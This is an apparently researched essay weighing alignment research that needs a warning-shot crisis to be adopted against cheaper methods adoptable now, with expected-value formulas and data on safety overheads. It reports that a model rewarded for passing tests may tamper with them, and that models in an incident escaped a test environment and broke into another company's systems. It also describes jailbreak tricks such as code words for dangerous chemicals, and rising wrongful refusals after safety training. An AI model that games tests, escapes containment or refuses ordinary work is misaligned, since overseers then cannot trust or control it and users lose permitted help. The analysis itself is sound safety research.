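# Expected value of alignment research that needs a crisis to be adopted, compared with research adoptable now

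## Costly safety methods, competition and warning shots

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend and stay responsive to human oversight. Systems sometimes learn something other than what their developers meant to teach them. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Such a fault is a nuisance in a chatbot but dangerous in a system that can run code for days or break into computers. Many researchers fear that a capable enough system with the wrong aims could permanently escape human control. Greater skill does not remove the problem. In his Effective Altruism Global talk *Current work in AI alignment*, Paul Christiano (2020) separated alignment (whether a system is trying to do what people want) from competence (whether it succeeds). He expected competence to improve with time while alignment remained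 a separate challenge.

Many methods for making AI systems safer also make them slower, weaker or more expensive, so a leading AI company that adopts them alone may lose customers to rivals that do not. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

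Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. The third version, released in February (Anthropic, 2026), dropped that pledge. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main justification was a collective action problem, because the risk depends on every leading developer and a company that slowed alone would fall behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that no longer wants to keep a promise has an obvious motive to blame its rivals, but the employees' statement, which came from people at several competing firms, describes the same pressure.

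### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, sometimes called the safety tax, is the performance developers lose, or the extra effort or time they spend, when they build an AI system with a safety method rather than without one. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided it into three forms in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT.

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability or usefulness. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose conservative safety restrictions also hindered some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and won more users, though Leike grants that the products differed in other ways too. A more recent example comes from monitoring, in which a second system checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*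 (2025) found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power to match the larger one, and OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax".

Leike proposed converting performance taxes into money by counting the extra inference compute (the computing spent on running a model, rather than training it) that the safer model needs to match the unsafe model's performance. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%. In Leike's second example, the model needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. Leike gives the tax as 40%, but it is 30% if only the three extra answers are counted, as in the first example.

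A *development tax* is the researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback needed to make a model safe. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, the first model in OpenAI's products to be trained on human feedback, cost between 5 and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so the same work would be a smaller share of a bigger project. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all tool use by its stronger models during evaluations and training by trial and error. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with wide variation between workloads.

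A *time-to-deployment tax* is a delay in releasing a model. Leike writes that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took about nine months, and that by the time of the essay OpenAI could repeat the steps in three because it could reuse the code and data. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI postponed the June 2026 launch of its GPT-5.6 models by some weeks while US officials reviewed their security risks. Although a government review is not an alignment method, a developer that adds a month of safety training loses sales in the same way.

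Technical papers often use the term only for the first form. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only lost reasoning ability. These definitions are useful for comparing training methods but too narrow to predict what a company will do, because a safety method could leave every test score unchanged and still delay a release by half a year.

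Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch models. This was an informed guess, so the exact number is not reliable. OpenAI's 20% overhead does not refute it, because much of that overhead falls on internal work, where no customer is comparing prices, and because the company expanded its monitoring only after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Competition only partly explains why a performance tax could be prohibitive. Even a monopolist's customers would pay less for a weaker model, and each week of delay would lose the company revenue.

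The same method can be affordable in one use and too expensive in another. Leike considers a developer that uses AI systems to do alignment research. Suppose the computing for that research would cost 1% as much as the next model. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%. A developer might well accept this, but it could not sell a chatbot that cost eleven times as much to run as its rivals' chatbots.

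In this section, a safety method is *costly* if its alignment tax is too high for competing developers to accept in ordinary conditions, and *cheap* if they would adopt it without a crisis. Because the distinction depends on developers' behaviour, a method's classification can change.

### Two responses to the tax

Christiano distinguished two ways to deal with the alignment tax. One is to make developers willing to accept it. Policymakers can come to care enough to require this, or developers can agree to accept the tax together so that nobody loses ground. "Pacing the Frontier" is one such attempt. Another is the proposal that Senator Scott Wiener's office published on behalf of lawmakers from several US states, who called on the leading companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing their work, with third-party verification.

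The other response is technical work to make the tax smaller. Researchers either improve kinds of AI that are easy to align until they can compete with the rest, or find ways to align the kinds that developers already build. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is an example of designing for a low tax. The method adds synthetic documents to the text on which a model first trains, to give it better tendencies from the start. It needs no new algorithm or architecture and appears to have little effect on general abilities. The paper presents this as a selling point, arguing that developers are more likely to use techniques that are simple to implement and reduce capability only slightly.

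The two kinds of research competing for people and money correspond to these responses. *Research adoptable now* covers work on methods with a low tax and work that lowers a method's tax enough to qualify. *Crisis-contingent research* develops methods with a high tax in advance, so that they are ready if a crisis creates demand. People who do it accept that the tax will stay high and bet that willingness to bear it will rise.

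That willingness comes in degrees. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks safety plans by the political will behind them. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and allows ten years for heavy investment in safety. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its head start of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited computing power. A method that takes a year to put in place is realistic under Plan A, perhaps under Plan B, and useless under the other two. Crisis-contingent research makes sense for people who think the world is now near the bottom of this list and that an alarming event could move it up.

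### Warning shots and adoption

Such an event is usually called a *warning shot*, meaning an incident short of catastrophe that shows a danger from AI systems. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", which excludes harm that people do with an obedient AI system. Other writers include that harm, and some reserve the term for events that change minds. That last definition can't be used to study how often warning shots change minds, because an incident that changes no minds doesn't count as one.

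This section therefore also uses a narrower term, *clear warning shot*, for a warning shot that decision-makers notice and attribute to the AI system's own behaviour. Either condition can fail. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post that favours an immediate halt to building more capable AI, discusses a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help. Everybody would notice the pandemic, but proving that a chatbot had contributed to it would be harder than establishing where COVID-19 came from, which investigators still dispute. The post's definition requires only that people perceive AI as the cause. That is too broad for costly alignment methods, because a government that blames a criminal or a hostile state for an AI-assisted attack will go after them and has little reason to demand that developers change how they train their models.

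The post lists further conditions for a warning shot to succeed, including that it comes early enough to act on, that it turns people against further AI development, and that a well-formed response is already available. These conditions are distinct from clarity, because a perfectly clear incident can still come too late or happen before a response is ready. The last condition is the one that researchers can influence if their work needs a crisis to be adopted.

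They ultimately hope for *adoption*, which means that the developers whose models carry the risk use a method on their most capable models for as long as the risk lasts. This standard is deliberately demanding, because a trial on last year's model doesn't protect anyone from this year's, and if one company adopts a method while an equally capable rival does not, the rival's models are as dangerous as before. Duration may be the hardest part. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios for *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that how long such efforts last would depend partly on market pressures. The same pressures made the method costly to begin with, and they return as the alarm fades.

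### Two projects and one decision

An invented example makes the choice concrete. Three researchers have two years, and there are two projects they could take on.

The first is *stepwise checking*, a costly method. The AI system must write out each step of its work in plain language, and a second model, weaker but better understood, must approve the step before the system continues. This triples the computing needed for a given task, a tax of 200% in Leike's measure, and delays the release of a new model by four months. No developer would adopt the method while its rivals did not. After two years the researchers would have a working prototype on a mid-sized model, measurements of how often the checker misses something, and instructions for building the full version, but developers would not use any of it until a crisis.

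The second is the *training-data method*, which is similar to *Alignment Pretraining*. The researchers write and test documents in which AI systems accept correction and report their own mistakes, and developers mix these into their models' training data. The method adds 1% to the cost of training, with no delay and no measurable loss of ability. A developer could use the results in its next model.

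Stepwise checking would do more good than the training-data method if both were in use. It can stop a harmful action by a system whose training has gone wrong, provided that the written steps reflect what the system is actually doing. The training-data method makes bad tendencies rarer but doesn't catch those that remain. However, the training-data method has a good chance of being in use within a year or two, while stepwise checking may never be used.

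The decision is how to spend the next six researcher-years. The standard is expected value, meaning how much each project would lower the probability of catastrophe if its results were adopted, weighted by the chance of adoption. Three kinds of people face this decision from different positions. A researcher choosing a topic has one career and particular skills, and may be much better at one project than the other. A funder can fund both and has to decide how much to give each, taking into account what other funders already support. The head of a safety team inside an AI company can put a method that takes few resources into the next model fairly directly, and would also be among the first people executives asked for a plan after a warning shot.

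## The expected-value model

Stepwise checking can prevent a catastrophe only if there is a clear warning shot, the method is ready by then, developers respond by adopting it, and it works. One way to estimate the chance of all four happening is to give each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and then multiply the probabilities.

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the overall danger from AI, based on six premises about the years up to 2070. The first is that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks (65%). The last is that a permanent loss of human power amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%, given the other five). Multiplying the six probabilities gave about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later.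 The same arithmetic works for a research project, except that the last number is the size of a benefit, so the product is an expected value.

### The factors and the break-even condition

For research that needs a crisis to be adopted, the calculation starts with the probability that a clear warning shot comes early enough for developers to use the method before a catastrophe.

The next term is the probability that developers adopt the method, given that the shot has happened and a working version is ready. The estimate should exclude the chance that the method isn't ready, because the advance contribution already covers it.

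The advance contribution is how much the researchers' work now raises the probability that a working version exists when developers want it. Suppose that probability is 50% if the three researchers work on stepwise checking now, and 30% if they do something else, because other people may build it or developers may rush it through after the incident. The advance contribution is then 0.2. Its size depends on when the incident happens. If it happens next year, few others will have had time to build stepwise checking, but if it happens in ten years, many may have. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that earlier work on existential risks is worth more, all else being equal, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the risks later.

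The final factor is the benefit if adopted, in percentage points. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI when the value of safety research is uncertain, nobody has measured how much such research lowers the risk. The paper expresses risk as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). It cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the probability is 75% over a period of full-speed AI progress, equivalent to a hazard of about 1.39.

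Suppose a method halves the hazard from the day developers adopt it. If they adopt it at the start, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 50%, a benefit of 25 points. If they adopt it when half the hazard has passed, the probability of catastrophe in the remaining period falls from 50% to 29%, a benefit of 21 points. The chance of reaching that point without a catastrophe is only 50%. The model should include this chance in the probability that a warning shot comes in time, so the benefit should cover only the risk that remains at adoption.

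Multiplying the four factors gives:

**Value of crisis-contingent research = P(clear warning shot in time) × P(adoption given the shot) × advance contribution × benefit if adopted**

Research adoptable now doesn't need a shot, so a single probability replaces two:

**Value of research adoptable now = P(adoption without a crisis) × advance contribution × benefit if adopted**

This probability is less than 1 because researchers choosing a project can't be sure that developers would adopt their method without a crisis. The training-data method might reduce a model's abilities more than the researchers expected, or one of the leading developers might prefer its own technique.

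To compare the two projects, it helps to have a name for the overall probability that developers adopt a method that is ready. Call it the *chance of use*. For the training-data method, it is the probability of adoption without a crisis. For stepwise checking, it is the probability of a shot multiplied by the probability of adoption given the shot. The projects are equally valuable when:

**benefit of costly method ÷ benefit of cheap method = (chance of use × advance contribution, for the cheap method) ÷ (chance of use × advance contribution, for the costly method)**

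The researchers should choose stepwise checking if its benefit is larger than this break-even multiple of the training-data method's benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of use is 0.6 for the training-data method and 0.15 for stepwise checking. If the advance contributions are equal, stepwise checking has to bring more than four times the benefit. If methods like the training-data one already attract so many researchers that three more would contribute only half as much there, the threshold falls to two.

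The ratio of the two projects' benefits is easier to estimate than either benefit alone. People disagree enormously about the overall probability of catastrophe, but an error that doubles both benefits leaves the ratio unchanged. A researcher who can't say whether stepwise checking is worth one percentage point or ten may still have a reasonable view of how it compares with the training-data method. The condition ranks only these two projects. If a third project would make better use of the same six researcher-years, it should be chosen over both.

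### Why the chance of adoption must be conditional

The chance of a warning shot and developers' willingness to make sacrifices for safety may have a common cause. If they do, estimating them separately and multiplying gives the wrong result.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the open world, companies disclose incidents and outsiders investigate them. The chance of a clear warning shot is 0.8, and the chance of adoption after it is 0.5. In the secretive world, companies hide what they can, and the chances are 0.2 and 0.1. The chance of both a warning shot and adoption is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 in the open world and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 in the secretive one, so the overall chance is the average, 0.21. Multiplying the average chance of a warning shot (0.5) by the average chance of adoption after one (0.3) gives 0.15, which is too low because both chances are higher in the open world.

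Using the averages gives the wrong answer because a warning shot makes the open world more likely. Shots are four times as likely in that world, so a shot raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.8. The chance of adoption given a shot is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, and the chance of both a shot and adoption is 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21. In the earlier illustration, using 0.21 instead of 0.15 lowers the break-even multiple from 4 to about 2.9. Anyone who estimates the chance of adoption from today's politics, rather than from the politics that would follow a shot, could reject a worthwhile project.

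A common cause can also lower the chance of getting both an incident and adoption. Fierce competition may make incidents frequent and developers unwilling to pay for safety. If the chances of an incident and of adoption after one are 0.8 and 0.1 in a fiercely competitive world, and 0.2 and 0.5 in a calmer one, the averages still multiply to 0.15, but the true chance of both is only 0.09. The break-even multiple is then almost 7. Both mechanisms are plausible, so the direction of the correction must also be estimated.

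The benefit should also be weighted by how often a shot leads to adoption in each world. Suppose that AI systems are more dangerous in the world with more shots, so that stepwise checking is worth 4 points there and 1 point in the other. The simple average is 2.5. But with the open and secretive worlds' probabilities, 95% of the cases in which a shot leads to adoption occur in the more dangerous world, so the correct average is nearly 3.9.

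### Terms the simple formula omits

Developers might accept a high alignment tax even if no clear warning shot occurs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows how this could happen in a game between two profit-maximising firms. At every moment each firm chooses a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (a full race), while safety research advances at a fixed rate between the two. When it is very dangerous for capabilities to run ahead of safety, slowing down is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by departing from it) and racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes slowing down more likely but can't guarantee it.

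This game involves no government and requires no incident. However, its firms know how large the danger is. Real executives disagree about that, and a warning shot is one of the few things that might bring them to agree. The result is therefore a good reason to put the chance of adoption without a warning shot above zero, but a weak reason to make it large.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes another route to adoption. A developer that shares safety researchers' concerns but has a rival close behind will choose the methods that add the most safety for the burden they impose. A developer under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will choose whatever satisfies them. Whether it adopts a method then depends partly on the burden, but also on how easily people can understand the demand, who happens to like the method and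 whether outsiders can verify compliance. It might therefore choose a more burdensome method that inspectors can check over a less burdensome one that they can't.

The total probability that a costly method is used is P(shot) × P(adoption given the shot) + P(no shot) × P(adoption given no shot). In the example with the open and secretive worlds, a 4% chance of adoption without a warning shot raises the total from 21% to 23%.

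**Methods adoptable now that also help after a crisis.** Developers who ignored the training-data method might adopt it after a crisis, when they want something they can use at once. The chance that they use it is therefore P(adoption without a crisis) + P(no such adoption) × P(a crisis followed by adoption). Suppose the chance of adoption without a crisis is 0.6, the chance of a crisis is 0.5, and the chance that a crisis persuades developers who had ignored the method is also 0.5. The total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

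With both corrections, the break-even multiple rises from 2.9 to about 3.0 (0.7 ÷ 0.23). The corrections nearly cancel only because the chance of adoption without a warning shot is so small. If that chance were 20%, stepwise checking's chance of use would be 0.31 and the multiple would fall to about 2.3.

The formulas treat adoption as all or nothing, but Greenblatt's ranking of safety plans suggests a finer scale. A warning shot might create enough political will for a leading company to use its few months' lead for safety, but too little for the full version of stepwise checking. A more careful estimate multiplies the probability of each level of adoption by its benefit, then adds the results. If a warning shot brings a 0.1 chance of full adoption worth 6 points and a 0.3 chance of partial adoption worth 2 points, the expected benefit is 1.2 points, compared with 0.6 if only full adoption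 is counted.

Preparing a method can do harm whether or not anyone ever adopts it, so this harm needs a separate term, subtracted from the product of the other terms. Even a small harm can matter, because it isn't multiplied by a low chance of use. For example, a project with a chance of use of 0.21, an advance contribution of 0.2 and a benefit of 5 points has an expected value of 0.21 points. A harm of 0.05 points would cancel almost a quarter of that value.

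One possible harm is false alarms. *Preparing for a warning shot* warns that such preparation has its own dangers, and notes that researchers who believe the risks are very high may, consciously or not, emphasise ambiguous evidence to encourage caution. People who have spent two years on a method that needs a crisis have an additional motive to see one in a minor incident. If they raise the alarm too often, decision-makers may not listen when a clear warning shot comes.

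Another is *risk compensation*, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. *Notes on risk compensation* models a simple case with one AI lab. People outside the lab do an amount of safety work S, and the lab then chooses the capability C of the system it deploys. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If humanity survives, the lab's payoff is C + k, where k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab maximises (C + k) × e^(−C/S), so it chooses C = S − k whenever S is larger than k. The probability of survival is then e^(k/S − 1).

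If k is zero, the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work outsiders do, because the lab uses all of it to build more capable systems. If k is positive, which is the more natural assumption, extra safety work makes survival less likely. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 47%.

This result depends on the assumption that the lab can always gain more from greater capability. In the post's aviation comparison, the first safety improvements made flying attractive and so led to more crashes, but later ones made each flight much safer because airlines gain little by flying recklessly. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model with several competing companies. In this model, competition can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but the breakthrough increases total risk only under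 restrictive assumptions that the group considers highly unlikely to hold in practice. If companies are already building the most capable systems they can, a safety improvement always reduces risk.

Risk compensation affects the two projects differently. If developers take more risks because they use the training-data method, its benefit shrinks, and the estimate should reflect that. With stepwise checking, developers might take more risks now because they expect to have a remedy later. If no crisis comes, nobody uses the remedy and only the extra risk remains. This effect seems unlikely to be large while stepwise checking is an unfinished prototype that triples computing needs, since few executives would find that reassuring. It would be more serious if a developer publicly justified racing ahead by pointing to a finished emergency plan.

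With these terms added, the break-even condition becomes a comparison of the projects' totals. Each total is the full chance of use multiplied by the advance contribution and the benefit, minus the harm. The project with the larger total is the better choice.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Multiplying several probabilities tends to give a small number, and some critics think the method biases the answer downwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the *multiple stage fallacy*. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. After Trump passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

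Yudkowsky identified three errors in estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. People don't update enough when they assume that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can drive the estimate for almost anything towards zero.

Nate Soares made the same objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their combined estimate will be near 1 in 2^*n*, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Extra steps lowered Soares's own estimate too. His probabilities multiplied to 77% with three premises but about 69% with six, although he knew about the bias and was trying to avoid it.

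Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events) to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise, given that the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
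| Building advanced AI that plans strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
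| **All six multiplied** | **about 5%** | **about 0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate** | **about 5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was about five times the product of their estimates for the separate premises. The fallacy would produce such a gap, but the gap doesn't prove that they committed it. The figures in the table are medians, and the product of a group's medians isn't necessarily the median of its members' own products, so a gap could appear even if every forecaster was consistent.

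The main reply to the objection is that some outcomes do require several things to happen. In answer to Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of predicting that someone will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. Anyone estimating that probability should multiply. A short argument can also depend on steps it doesn't state. When Carlsmith reduced the six premises to three, his answer was still about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics will work Yudkowsky had also criticized, replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had looked for alternative routes and found none of comparable likelihood.

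Crisis-contingent research is conjunctive in this sense by definition, since both the crisis and the adoption have to happen. People can still make the mistakes described in the objection when they estimate the factors, but each mistake has a remedy. Carlsmith recommends making any common cause a separate premise, as the example with two worlds does. The terms for adoption without a crisis and for partial adoption cover the alternative routes.

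*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite danger, that listing enough routes to an outcome and giving each a modest probability makes the total too high. Four extra routes by which developers might adopt stepwise checking, at 5% each and with no overlap, would nearly double its chance of use from 0.21 to 0.41. Each route should therefore have its own evidence.

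The reluctance to use extreme probabilities is harder to correct, and it can bias the answer up or down, depending on how likely a shot and adoption are. If their true chances are 0.9 and 0.8, a cautious forecaster who says 0.6 for both gets 0.36 instead of 0.72. If the true chances are 0.2 and 0.1, a forecaster who says 0.3 for both gets 0.09 instead of 0.02, which makes crisis-contingent research look more than four times as valuable as it is.

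A funder could check the product of the factors by estimating the chance of use directly, asking how likely the leading developers are to be using stepwise checking within ten years because of an AI incident. Good Judgment's survey did something similar when it asked the superforecasters whether their product differed from the probability they would have given without breaking the question into parts. If the direct answer is 0.4 and the product is 0.21, one of the factors may be too low, the product may omit a route to adoption, or the direct guess may be careless. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*, by an analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute, warns against relying on clever models that leave little room for judgement, and a gap between the two figures shows where judgement is needed.

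Even careful estimates will be rough. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the 5% estimate ranged from 1% to 40%. It is therefore better to calculate the break-even multiple for a range of values than for one. If the training-data method's chance of use is 0.6 and the advance contributions are equal, the multiple falls from 12 to 1.5 as stepwise checking's chance of use rises from 0.05 to 0.4. With twenty times the benefit, stepwise checking would be the better choice anywhere in that range, but with twice the benefit it would need a chance of use above 0.3.

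## Methods developers adopt without a crisis, and what research on them is worth

The comparison so far assumed a 60% chance that developers would adopt the training-data method without a crisis, and almost no chance that they would adopt stepwise checking. Both figures were guesses. Since 2025, developers and academics have published enough measurements of the burden safety methods impose for a rough test of guesses like these.

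### A test for whether a method needs a crisis

Leike divides a method's tax into three forms: performance, development and delay. Each can be compared with the highest tax of the same form that competing developers have already accepted, for the same kind of use, with no incident pushing them. Developers can adopt a method without a crisis if it stays below those levels in all three forms, but a method that far exceeds any of them needs a crisis. Methods in between should be given a probability of adoption without a crisis instead of being put in either category.

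The conditions on the comparison rule out, for example, using OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead to estimate how much a company would add to the cost of a chatbot if no incident had occurred. The comparison should also use the least willing developer, because every company whose models carry the risk has to adopt the method.

OpenAI spent months and money turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which is a precedent for a developer accepting substantial development costs and delay. But InstructGPT was also much more useful to customers, and developers may not accept as much for a method that only makes a model safer.

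The best evidence on the computing spent on customers' requests comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that watch conversations with Claude and block help with weapons of mass destruction. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first version's overhead of about 23%, together with its refusals of harmless requests, "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They describe a successor with about 1% overhead as practical for production. The line between low and high overhead therefore probably lies somewhere between 1% and 23%, based on evidence from one company. Stepwise checking, at 200%, is far above that range.

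Better records would narrow the gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they allocate computing power and how well they oversee their AI agents, and it gives a snapshot of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic expects these figures to change if developers coordinate on pacing their work, so the current ones describe ordinary competition, as the test requires. If its rivals published the same figures, nobody would have to infer the alignment taxes developers accept from remarks in research papers.

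### How the classifiers' tax fell

Constitutional Classifiers protect against people misusing an obedient model, so they aren't strictly an alignment method. They are still worth studying because their overhead is unusually well documented across versions and because a similar design can detect a model's own misbehaviour.

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but needed a lot of computing and refused too many harmless requests. An updated version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the computing needed and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

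Attackers still got through by scattering fragments of a harmful request through an innocent document, or by having Claude answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. The original system judged questions and answers separately, so Anthropic replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer alongside its question. This halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but raised the cost of running the safeguard by half.

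Anthropic then saved compute by putting a smaller classifier in front of the stronger one. The smaller classifier checks all traffic and passes on only about a tenth of it. Because this first stage escalates suspicious conversations instead of refusing them, it can tolerate many false alarms. In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

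| Version | Added computing | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 23.7% | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both together | about 36% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier first, strong one for suspicious cases | about 7% | 0.009 |
| Linear probe first, probe and strong classifier for suspicious cases | about 1% | 0.005 |

The two middle overheads are approximate because they are calculated from the published cost ratios and the versions guarded different Claude models. The last vulnerability rate is based on a single success in 198,000 attempts. Still, the direction is clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell to 0.05% over a month of real traffic.

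The tax rose by half before it fell. Anyone who measured it at the second version would have concluded that it was high, and that conclusion would have been wrong within about a year. When nobody has yet tried to make a method efficient, the tax measured on a prototype is best treated as an upper limit.

### What safety training costs

Training methods add little to the cost of running a model, so the tax is mainly lost ability. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model, to refuse 1,000 harmful questions, using two kinds of examples, one with a short stock thought before each refusal and the other with long reasoning.

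Training on the short examples cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%. It also cut average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. Training on the long examples lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions. Each training run took at most 15 minutes on eight chips. So a method can have almost no development tax but a severe performance tax, which can't be detected from budgets alone.

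Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists some, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the safety training changes the rest. *SAVeR²* takes a more general approach. Each training step moves the model's parameters in some direction. The method computes one direction that would improve safety, *g_s*, and another that would improve reasoning, *g_r*. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨*g_s*, *g_r*⟩ is negative, it replaces the safety direction with

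**g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ ÷ ‖g_r‖²) × g_r**

This subtracts only the part of the safety step that would undo reasoning. The rest is perpendicular to the reasoning direction, so a small enough step leaves reasoning intact.

A 14-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3, while its general ability score went from 73.4 to 73.8. A 671-billion-parameter model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only 0.7 points of general ability overall, but its score on one of two programming tests fell from 39.8 to 33.7, which would matter to a company that sells coding assistants. Wrongful refusals also rose from 4.7% to 22.3% on sets of harmless prompts that test for them, even after extra training to prevent this. Many of these prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic would be much lower.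 Customers would still notice the refusals, which the paper's measure of the tax doesn't count.

In under two years, the drawbacks of this kind of safety training have gone from clear to borderline. But the training is meant to stop models from answering harmful requests, which falls short of giving them the right aims.

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to that and is the real counterpart of the training-data method. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On scenarios from textbooks, which no synthetic document covered, it fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the effect survived the usual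 later training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the models trained with the synthetic documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary ones.

The development tax is small, because a developer can add the documents in the last 1% of a base model's training and keep most of the benefit. The performance tax is larger than in the invented example. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points from 49%, a relative loss of roughly 4 to 8%, which is close to the 10% that Leike guessed might be prohibitive. Some of the loss may be chance, since the researchers could afford only one training run per model, and some may arise because others had tuned the original training text to do well on several of the same tests. The versions that received the documents late lost about 2 points. A leading developer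 could probably reduce the loss with a few attempts, so the performance tax is probably low, but a 60% chance of adoption without a crisis seems about right and 90% seems too high.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

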